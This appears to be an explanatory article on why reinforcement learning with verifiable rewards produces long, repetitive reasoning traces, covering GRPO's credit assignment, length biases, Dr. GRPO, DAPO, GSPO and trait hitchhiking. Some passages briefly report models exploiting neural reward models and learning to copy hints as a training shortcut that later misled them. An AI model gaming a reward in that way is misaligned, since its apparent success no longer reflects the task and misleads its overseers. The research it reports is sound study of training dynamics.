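# Verbose and repetitive reasoning traces from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

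## What the reward scores and what it leaves free

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models with a reward that comes from an automatic check of the outcome, such as a matching answer or a passed test. AI developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other subjects where a computer can check the answer. Models trained this way write a long reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought) before they answer. The trace can run to thousands of words, and much of it looks like waste. The model often writes words like "wait" and "hmm", checks the same result two or three times, and may repeat a passage until the program cuts it off. Occasionally the text becomes impossible for a human to follow. The reward is only one of several things that shape a trace, and it measures little of what the trace contains.

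### The base model and the verifier

Training starts from a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. To generate a response, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A complete response, including both the trace and the answer, is called a rollout. Because tokens are picked at random, the same question gives a different rollout each time, and RLVR depends on those differences.

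The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The company had trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese or English.

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores rollouts with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open language model, introduced the name RLVR for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a verification function, which returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between signals that a program can check and models of human preference.

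Such a verifier can be very simple. For mathematics questions, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program scored the answer 1 if it matched a reference and 0 otherwise. Code that the model wrote had to pass test cases. The science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

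None of these checks evaluates the trace. A rollout that reaches the right letter after a page of nonsense gets the same reward of 1 as one with a clean derivation. Verifiers also make mistakes, but these too are about the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats verifiers as noisy channels that reject some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones.

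### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the program samples a group of $G$ rollouts; DeepSeek used 16 per question and 32 questions per step. The verifier gives every rollout a reward $r_i$. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, where the advantage is how much better or worse a rollout scored than the others from the same question:

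$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model answers the question "How many two-digit numbers are divisible by 7 but not by 2?" four times. Two rollouts give the correct answer, 6, and two give wrong answers.

| Rollout | Length in tokens | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 900 | 6 | 1 | +1 |
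| C | 70 | 13 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 400 | 7 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so a right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Rollouts A and B have the same advantage, even though B used fifteen times as many tokens to reach the same answer.

The size of the advantage depends on how rare success is in the group. If a fraction $q$ of the group is right, the formula gives $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ to each right rollout and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ to each wrong one. A right rollout gets +1.73 when one in four is right and +3.87 when one in sixteen is, so training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard question, including any odd phrasing in it. If all the rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters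 out such groups.

The last part of the step changes the model. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. Training adjusts the network to increase

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

A positive advantage makes it profitable to raise $\rho$, which means making that token more likely the next time the same text precedes it. A negative advantage makes it profitable to lower $\rho$. The clip removes the incentive to push the probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, which keeps single updates small. (How GRPO averages these terms over a rollout matters too: Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, find a separate length bias there,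 which belongs to the loss and not to the reward.)

### The same credit for every token

The advantage is indexed by $i$ but not $t$, so it is the same for every token in a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* sets it to the rollout's normalised reward, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) also notes that it is constant across the response. Suppose rollout B contains this passage: "There are 13 two-digit multiples of 7. Wait. Seven of those are even, so 13 − 7 = 6." The observation about the even numbers decides the answer. Rollout C never made it and answered 13. Even if the "wait" did nothing, because the model would have gone on to the even numbers anyway, it receives the same +1 as that observation.

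Tokens that receive equal credit can still change by different amounts. With the usual softmax output layer, the gradient on the chosen token's own score is proportional to $A_i(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. For the same $A_i$, the gradient for a "wait" that had a 30% chance is seventy times as large as for a digit that had a 99% chance.

Chance associations between a word and the reward also tend to cancel out. If rollout D had contained a "wait" as well, its −1 would have offset the +1 from rollout B. Over thousands of groups, if a word appears equally often in right and wrong rollouts, in similar places, its updates sum to roughly zero and it stays about as common as it was. A word reliably becomes more common only if it goes along with correct answers, either because it helps or because it tends to appear next to something that helps. A reward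 for correctness therefore doesn't inherently favor or penalize filler (text whose removal leaves the model's answer and accuracy unchanged), and without a penalty, a great deal of filler can survive.

Training need not assign credit so coarsely. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, which gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains an additional network to predict the final reward from a partial response, so different tokens can have different advantages. DeepSeek had reasons to avoid both methods. Its researchers had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale training. They also argued that the final reward cannot be predicted well from half a long trace, since the model may later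 revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

### What "unconstrained" does and does not mean

RLVR is unconstrained when its reward has no term for the length, style or language of the reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in the version *Nature* published in September 2025, similarly describes R1-Zero's reward as depending on the correctness of the final answer, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". "Unconstrained" refers only to the reward, and several other parts of the set-up still limit what a trace can look like.

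R1-Zero earned a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for enclosing its reasoning between two tags. The model was also prompted to reason first and answer afterwards. The format reward doesn't score the reasoning inside the tags, and it stops affecting training fairly soon. Once every rollout in a group uses the tags, it adds the same constant to each score, and subtracting the group mean removes it. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses no format reward, on the grounds that one can hinder exploration.

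DeepSeek capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. A rollout that reaches the cap before it reaches an answer fails, because the verifier has nothing to match. The cap therefore somewhat discourages traces that never end, but it doesn't penalize a trace that wanders for 20,000 tokens and then finishes correctly.

The base model's habits probably constrain the trace more than either of these. RLVR can only reinforce text that the model samples, and at the start of training the model samples text in the base model's style. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, on 500 questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, using R1-Zero's own prompt. Its responses already included "Aha", "wait" and offers to verify the problem. One response read "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking." The reward therefore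 did not introduce this kind of language, though it may have reinforced it.

The remaining limit is the KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. GRPO estimates it from the ratio between the probability that the reference model gives to some text and the probability that the trained model gives to it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

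The KL term is zero when the model being trained and the reference model agree, and it grows as they diverge. In principle, a strong KL term would keep the trace close to ordinary language, because the base model learned from ordinary language. DeepSeek's was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. A token whose probability had fallen to half its reference value would incur a penalty of about 0.0003, whereas advantages were around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about twenty-five times over 10,400 steps, so the term slowed drift between replacements but did not limit the total.

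Where the KL term is applied also matters for length. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses accumulate a larger total penalty, which DeepSeek's researchers suggest may unintentionally hold length down. GRPO puts the term in the loss instead, and many later projects omit it. Tu and colleagues still describe a KL penalty to the base model as typical, but *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it to encourage exploration, and Liu and colleagues argue for dropping it. They reason that the trained model must stay close to the base model when a learned reward model scores it, because that reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, whereas a rule that compares two numbers is reliable on any text. This holds for scoring the answer, but it doesn't address the trace, which the KL term may also have restrained.

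### The case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. The team hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find for itself.

The gain in accuracy was large. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the share of single attempts that R1-Zero got right rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over repeated attempts reached 86.7%. (The first preprint put the single-attempt figure at 71.0%, and both numbers are in circulation.)

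Responses grew longer throughout training, as the model came to write hundreds and then thousands of tokens per question. Their length depended in part on a token cap that the researchers set. When Guo and colleagues doubled the cap at step 8,200, response length and accuracy both jumped at that step, which they attribute to the change. This fits poorly with their explanation that the growth came from "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", although the model may well have had a use for the extra room.

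The count of reflective words also rose five- to sevenfold over training, based on a list drawn up by three experts that included "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check". "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Longer responses have room for more of every word, so length alone may explain some of the rise. The spikes also came close to the change of cap. *DeepSeek-R1* does not connect the two, and the timing alone is not enough to establish whether they are connected.

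The paper's most famous example comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was asked for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$ for $a>1$. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and starts again. DeepSeek's researchers present this as the model learning to rethink, and call it an aha moment for themselves too. The trace is weak evidence for that claim. The new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first one did, and the printed text stops before any answer appears, so readers can't tell whether the pause helped.

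Other traces were hard to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace, and DeepSeek's description of the released model lists "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing". DeepSeek's researchers attribute the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. The reward did not penalize switching languages, so a tendency from the base model could persist.

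DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model from the same paper, needs separate treatment because much of its style comes from training data prepared before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had people rewrite R1-Zero traces in a natural, conversational voice, had a language model rewrite more traces using those as examples, and fine-tuned the base model on the collection. It also added a reward for keeping to one language. R1 more often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek's researchers warn that R1's vivid manner mainly reflects their own engineering, so a phrase such as "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" is more likely to come from that engineering than from the verifiable reward.

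Filtering R1's training data for correct answers did not remove all repeated reasoning. In one printed example, a problem about minimising a sum of square roots, the trace derives the right formula and continues, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." It then goes through five steps and arrives at the same formula. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that R1 still overthinks simple questions.

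### Five traits in one trace

All of these features can occur together. Here is an invented trace for the question about multiples of 7:

> Two-digit multiples of 7 run from 14 to 98, which makes 13. The even ones are the multiples of 14, from 14 to 98, which makes 7. So 13 − 7 = 6.
>
> Hmm. Wait. Let me list them: 21, 35, 49, 63, 77, 91. That is 6. Alternatively, count 7 × 3, 7 × 5, up to 7 × 13. Also 6.
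>
> But is 98 even? 98 is even, so leave it out.
>
> 奇数 only, 7k k奇 3..13 ok cnt-fin marg six tidy hence.
>
> Answer: 6

The verifier compares the last line with the reference and returns 1, and every token above it shares the credit.

The opening paragraph is *useful length*, which is text whose removal would make the model less likely to answer correctly. "Hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" are *hesitation words*, which signal a pause, a doubt or a change of direction, even if no change follows. The listing and the second count are *redundant checking*, reasoning that continues after the model has reached the correct answer and does not change it. This label depends on the outcome, because if the first count had been wrong, the same list would have been the most valuable line in the trace. The passage about 98 is a *loop*, the same passage or failed step repeated many times with no progress,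 though real loops can continue until they reach the token cap. The line after it is *illegible text*, which a reader other than the model cannot follow. The main obstacle there is "cnt-fin marg six tidy hence", since 奇数 just means "odd number" and a bilingual reader would understand it easily.

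## Why responses grow longer during training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew to thousands of tokens per question during training as its accuracy rose, and DeepSeek's researchers interpreted the growth as the model learning to think for longer. Other researchers have proposed different causes. The formula that turns advantages into updates may favor long wrong answers. The reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, and developers tend to fill their training sets with hard problems. These explanations are compatible, and most of the disagreement is over how much of the growth each one explains.

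### Longer traces that solve more problems

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it answers and more chances to catch a mistake. If the long rollouts for a question are right more often than the short ones, they will get positive advantages more often, and training will lengthen the model's responses even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

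The lengths of right and wrong answers have to be compared within each question, because GRPO measures each rollout only against others for the same question. Averages over a whole test set can mislead. Suppose a model gets an easy question right nine times in ten, with right answers averaging 210 tokens and wrong ones 200. It gets a hard question right one time in ten, with averages of 1,050 and 1,000. Right answers are longer on both questions, but when the two are pooled, right answers average 294 tokens and wrong ones 920, which makes length look harmful.

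R1-Zero's length and accuracy rose together, but this is only weak evidence that longer responses help, because the same would have happened if training had improved the model and separately made it wordier. Liu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, using a corrected version of GRPO with no built-in preference about length. Responses still grew longer as the training reward rose, so some of the growth probably comes from longer responses being right more often. With ordinary GRPO, however, length kept rising after the reward had started to level off, and greater accuracy explains this later growth less well.

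### The length bias in GRPO

Liu and colleagues traced the extra growth to a division in GRPO's formula. Let $m_{i,t}$ be the clipped term for token $t$ of rollout $i$. The algorithm averages these terms over the tokens of a rollout, and then averages the results over the $G$ rollouts in the group:

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{m_{i,1}+m_{i,2}+\dots+m_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens. At the first update after sampling, the model has not changed yet, so every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ equals 1 and the clip has no effect. The gradient is then

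$$\nabla J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after the question $x$ and the text so far. The update therefore pushes on each token with a strength of $A_i/(G|o_i|)$. With four rollouts, two right and two wrong, the strengths are as follows.

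| Rollout | Length in tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 200 | +1 | +1/800 |
| Long, right | 800 | +1 | +1/3,200 |
| Short, wrong | 200 | −1 | −1/800 |
| Long, wrong | 800 | −1 | −1/3,200 |

Each token of the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty that each token of the short wrong answer gets.

This may look fair, since the long answer has four times as many tokens and the pushes on every rollout add up to the same total, 1/4. It isn't what the mathematics of reinforcement learning calls for. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the inner sum in the gradient is simply $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)$. By a standard result, the gradient of the average of any score $f(o)$ is

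$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f(o)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(o)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\big]$$

with no division by length. If one treats the group's mean and standard deviation as fixed, a GRPO step is the correct step for a different score, $f(o)=A/|o|$. In effect, GRPO trains the model to maximize advantage per token. The short right answer scores 1/200 and the long right answer 1/800, while the long wrong answer scores −1/800 and the short wrong answer −1/200. Among right answers the shortest does best, and among wrong answers the longest loses least.

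Liu and colleagues also find that dividing by the group's standard deviation creates a difficulty bias, giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A question that the model gets right once in sixteen attempts counts about twice as much as one it gets right half the time.

### Dr. GRPO

The correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group mean. In the code, a constant such as the maximum number of tokens per response replaces the response's own length. With a constant of 1,000, every token in the example gets a push of 1/8,000, positive in the right answers and negative in the wrong ones. Because the pushes are equal in size, long wrong answers no longer get a weaker penalty per token than short ones. The overall scale matters little, because the developer can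 offset it by changing the learning rate.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on questions from the MATH training set, rewarding only correctness, and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. Dr. GRPO prevented the growth in response length that occurred late in training with GRPO. It also made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy.

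Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, showed a similar pattern after extra pretraining on mathematics. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length both rose, which a researcher could easily mistake for the emergence of long reasoning. Training with Dr. GRPO instead removed much of the rise in length.

In a separate run, 27 hours of Dr. GRPO training on eight GPUs raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3% with the same prompt format. There was no matching GRPO run for comparison, so this result shows only that the corrected formula can produce a strong model.

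### How much growth the bias explains

The bias shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones, so its effect on average length is smaller than the factor of four suggests. In the worked example, the effect is zero. The two long rollouts score +1/800 and −1/800, and the two short ones score +1/200 and −1/200, so the scores cancel at each length.

Lower accuracy alone doesn't upset this balance, because GRPO's advantages always sum to zero within a group. If one rollout in four is right, its advantage is +1.73 and each wrong one's is −0.58, so the right answer has the same total weight as the three wrong ones together. The two sides offset each other as long as right and wrong answers to a question have a similar spread of lengths. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) likewise judge the effect of the bias in GRPO "not very significant", because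 right and wrong rollouts contribute about equally to each step.

Wrong answers can still grow longer if the model can partly detect, while writing, that a trace is likely to end in a wrong answer, for example because it contains a contradiction or a failed attempt. Training could then lengthen the text that follows these signs and shorten the traces that are going well. This would increase the difference in length between right and wrong answers, which fits the finding that Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter.

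GRPO's bias toward longer wrong answers may be small. In a 2026 comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GRPO raised the average length of wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, or about 5%, and left right answers at 212. An effect of that size could not lengthen responses from hundreds of tokens to thousands. GSM8K problems are easy and their solutions short, so the bias might have a larger effect on competition problems, where models fail more often and have room for longer answers. It could also build up over a run as long as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. Even so, the GSM8K figures are a reason not to attribute most of R1-Zero's growth in length to this bias without further evidence.

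### PPO and the role of accuracy

GRPO's predecessor, PPO, should not have this bias, because its published formula adds up the token terms without dividing by response length. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source code bases that implement PPO, including the widely used trl, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divide by length anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the software packs text into fixed-length blocks, so dividing by length is harmless because the length is constant. Two of the five code bases, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, come from well-known attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. The bias may therefore have contributed to the growth in response length they report, as it may have in results from GRPO.

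The bias can matter more in PPO, because its advantages need not sum to zero for each question. In the simplest case, a right answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and the algorithm subtracts no baseline from the reward. Suppose three answers in four are wrong, whatever their length. The average reward is then −0.5, so the average score per token is −0.0025 for 200-token answers and about −0.0006 for 800-token answers. Short answers are penalized more per token, so the model moves toward long ones. If three in four are right, the average reward is +0.5, and the model moves toward short answers because they gain more per token. Liu, Yin and colleagues state the general rule that low accuracy lengthens responses and high accuracy shortens them.

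*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi et al., 2025) also links longer responses to how PPO passes the final reward back through the response. PPO commonly uses a decay factor $\lambda$, so a token $k$ places before the end receives a share $\lambda^k$ of the final reward. With $\lambda=0.95$, the shares add up to about 20 in any long response. A wrong answer with a reward of −1 therefore receives an average penalty per token of 20/200 = 0.1 at 200 tokens and 20/800 = 0.025 at 800. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that wrong answers push the model toward verbosity, and that responses keep getting longer when most training problems are unsolvable.

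The argument depends on how well PPO predicts failure. PPO subtracts the reward that its second network predicted, so if that network had predicted the −1 exactly, no penalty would be left to spread over the tokens. But DeepSeek's researchers argued that the reward is hard to predict partway through a long trace. Under GRPO, unsolvable problems don't affect length, because a group in which every rollout fails provides no training signal.

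### GSPO and DAPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 successor to GRPO, shows that a similar bias can make responses shorter. Its designers wanted more stable training for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. GRPO computes a separate probability ratio for every token, and these ratios fluctuate a great deal in such models. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole rollout:

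$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The exponent $1/|o_i|$ keeps long and short rollouts on a comparable scale, but it also divides each rollout's gradient by its length, as GRPO does.

The difference comes from how the two methods clip. GRPO clips each token separately, so a rollout can lose some of its tokens from the update and keep the rest, while GSPO clips the whole rollout at once. Developers often combine GSPO with Clip-Higher, a setting that lets the ratio move further above 1 than below it. Liu, Yin and colleagues used limits of 0.0025 above 1 and 0.002 below. A right answer drops out of the update when its ratio passes the upper limit, and a wrong answer drops out when its ratio passes the lower one. Because the lower limit is tighter, more wrong answers drop out. Most of the remaining update comes from right answers, and dividing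 by length favors the short ones.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text, once with GRPO and once with GSPO, changing only the loss formula. Responses grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO. The reward in both runs included the same small penalty for responses over 3,584 tokens, close to the 4,096-token cap, so the penalty can't explain why response lengths moved in opposite directions.

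Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO) multiplies each rollout's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. Response length then grew faster than under GSPO, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was up to 2.9% higher for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and up to 6.9% higher for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Dr. GRPO cancels the same division in GRPO, but its responses were shorter, with similar accuracy. The division's effect on average length therefore depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the update, which the clip helps determine. The LUSPO results also lend some support to the view that longer reasoning helps, since the models did better once the loss no longer suppressed length.

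DAPO, an algorithm that Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, takes yet another approach. It adds up the same clipped terms $m_{i,t}$ but divides by the total number of tokens in the group:

$$J_{\text{DAPO}}=\frac{\sum_{i,t}m_{i,t}}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}$$

The four rollouts in the worked example total 2,000 tokens, so each token gets a push of 1/2,000 in one direction or the other. Because GRPO's averaging dilutes the signal from long traces, Yu and colleagues wanted the model to learn more from the good ones and to be properly penalized for gibberish and repetition in the bad ones.

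DAPO retains a small length bias because it divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which includes the rollout's own tokens. Suppose the other fifteen rollouts in a group average 500 tokens. If the sixteenth is wrong and runs to 800 tokens, each of its tokens gets 93% of the penalty it would get if the rollout were 200 tokens long. Under GRPO, each would get 25%. DAPO's divisor also varies between questions, while Dr. GRPO's is constant, so under DAPO each token counts for less on questions that draw long responses.

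Responses often grow longer under GRPO, but plain GRPO can also shrink them. In 2026 experiments on audio reasoning, it reduced them to almost nothing. This may be because the model could answer the questions without reasoning. If short answers are right at least as often as long ones, the reward gives no advantage to longer traces.

### Training on hard problems

The choice of training problems can also determine whether responses grow or shrink. When Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO to train an image-and-text model on ViRL39K, a collection of questions about charts, diagrams and science, its responses became much shorter. Responses grew when they trained the same model on ViRL39K plus DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They attribute the change to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics problems require.

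That is plausible. Harder problems make long reasoning more useful, but they also lower the model's accuracy, which shifts the balance in the loss formula toward wrong answers and therefore toward longer responses. Adding the mathematics set also changed the subject matter. The experiment shows that the data affects length, but it doesn't separate these possible causes.

Developers often select harder questions deliberately. For their strongest model, Liu and colleagues kept only levels 3 to 5 of the five difficulty levels in MATH. Training can also shift toward harder questions without anyone planning it. As a model improves, it starts to get every rollout right on the easier questions, which then stop affecting training. DAPO explicitly removes these questions from the batch and samples others to replace them. With or without this step, a growing share of the training signal comes from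 questions that the model still sometimes gets wrong. If success on those questions takes more steps, responses will lengthen late in training even though the question set and the reward stay the same.

GRPO's difficulty bias can also lengthen responses. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions alike. The standard deviation is equally small when one rollout in sixteen is right and when fifteen are. Once the easy questions are gone from the training set, only the extra weight on the hard ones remains. Some developers add easy problems back to keep responses short.

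### Harmless traits that spread

The remaining explanation, the lack of a penalty on extra tokens, does not by itself account for growth in either length or filler. There is no reason to expect average length to rise unless longer responses succeed more often or the loss formula is biased toward them.

The connection with success doesn't have to be causal, though. Suppose half of a model's responses to a question include the phrase "let me be careful", and the phrase does nothing. The model happens to write it more often on attempts where it also sets up the problem properly, so 70% of responses with the phrase are right, against 30% of those without it. Now suppose a training step makes every right response 10% more likely and every wrong one 10% less likely. The share of responses with the phrase becomes

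$$0.5\times(0.7\times1.1+0.3\times0.9)=0.52$$

The phrase has gone from 50% to 52% in one step and will continue to spread for as long as it accompanies success.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this process trait hitchhiking. They show that it follows the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in a response, $T$ its average over all the responses that the model might write, and $\omega$ the probability of a response after a training step divided by its probability before. For any trait that one can measure from the text alone,

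$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

The average amount of the trait rises if the responses that became more likely tend to have more of it. In the example, the covariance is 0.02, which equals the change in the share. The equation has a second term for traits inside the network, such as the activity of a particular group of neurons, because the same text can produce different activity after an update.

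Response length is a trait of this kind. If $s$ is the number of tokens, the equation gives the exact change in average length at each step, and the explanations above are different accounts of why the covariance is positive. Long responses may gain probability because they are right more often, because the loss formula penalizes them less when they are wrong, or because the developer chose problems that need them. The equation gives only the combined effect of these influences. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast later ones.

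A simulation showed that correlation with quality alone can spread a useless trait. It used a simple model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined how likely each answer was to earn a reward. A trait with no effect on the reward was more or less common among the high-quality answers, depending on the setting. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it was associated with high quality and less common when it was associated with low quality. It could not spread if no available answer had it. The model was a table of separate answers, which is much simpler than a language model, because a language model can learn to write one part of a response without another.

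Soubki and colleagues then trained a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that someone had suggested a particular option, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%, and afterwards tested whether a wrong hint changed the model's answer. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. The Price equation predicted the final changes to within 0.033.

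Following hints, however, helped the model succeed during training. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that copies hints that are right half the time earns more reward than one that guesses. The behavior did damage only after training, when the hints were wrong, so it is closer to a shortcut than to a filler phrase that does nothing.

Another experiment tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 GRPO steps on GSM8K. Features that initially correlated positively with reward mostly became more active, those that correlated negatively mostly became less active, and uncorrelated ones stayed close to their starting levels. The changes leveled off after about three to five steps, though the model's accuracy kept improving. A trait's link with success can weaken during training, so an early rise may not continue. These experiments support the mechanism,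 but none measured response length or particular words, so they don't show whether it explains the rise of a word such as "wait", which base models already use.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which studies AI systems for signs of deception and other dangerous behavior, developed the framework mainly to find out what makes misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause. The same kind of analysis could in principle apply to verbal habits such as writing "wait" or repeating a check, because researchers can count how often these occur at each stage of training. The framework is not in itself evidence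 about why reasoning traces become wordy.

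## What "wait" and other hesitation words do

Hesitation words are easy to count and block, so researchers can test directly whether they are filler. Knowing where the words come from, or how often they appear near a useful change of direction, isn't enough to tell.

### Where the words come from

DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote words like "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues found signs of self-reflection in nearly all the base models they examined. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and "re-evaluate", while Llama models more often wrote "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the pretraining data.

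In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 18 reinforcement learning runs on open models, all starting from base models that almost never wrote "wait". In 17 of them, the trained model still wrote it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Yet accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens, though some of that gain is not better reasoning, because the prompt format held the base model's score down. The exception was a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, which ended at 0.29 per 1,000 tokens and whose base had written the word once in 434,190 tokens. These results fit the simulation of trait hitchhiking, in which a trait could not spread if no available answer had it.

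Models usually learn to write "wait" from their training data. In the checkpoints released from each stage of OLMo-3's training, "wait" appears 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on another model's traces has the same effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way whose base models lacked the word, 13 began using it. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was fine-tuned on R1's traces, the rate rose from under 0.01 to 3.25 per 1,000 tokens.

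How reinforcement learning changes the frequency of an inherited "wait" depends on the recipe. OLMo-3's recipe raised it from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens, and the recipe for MiMo-7B, a Xiaomi model, raised it from 4.95 to 6.62. GRPO without a KL term, starting from the same base as one of those recipes, did not multiply it. When Kou and colleagues taught a model the word by fine-tuning and then applied their own GRPO recipe, the word disappeared. RLVR can therefore amplify a habit the model already had, as it seems to have done in R1-Zero, but it does not always do so.

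### Why hesitation goes with wrong answers

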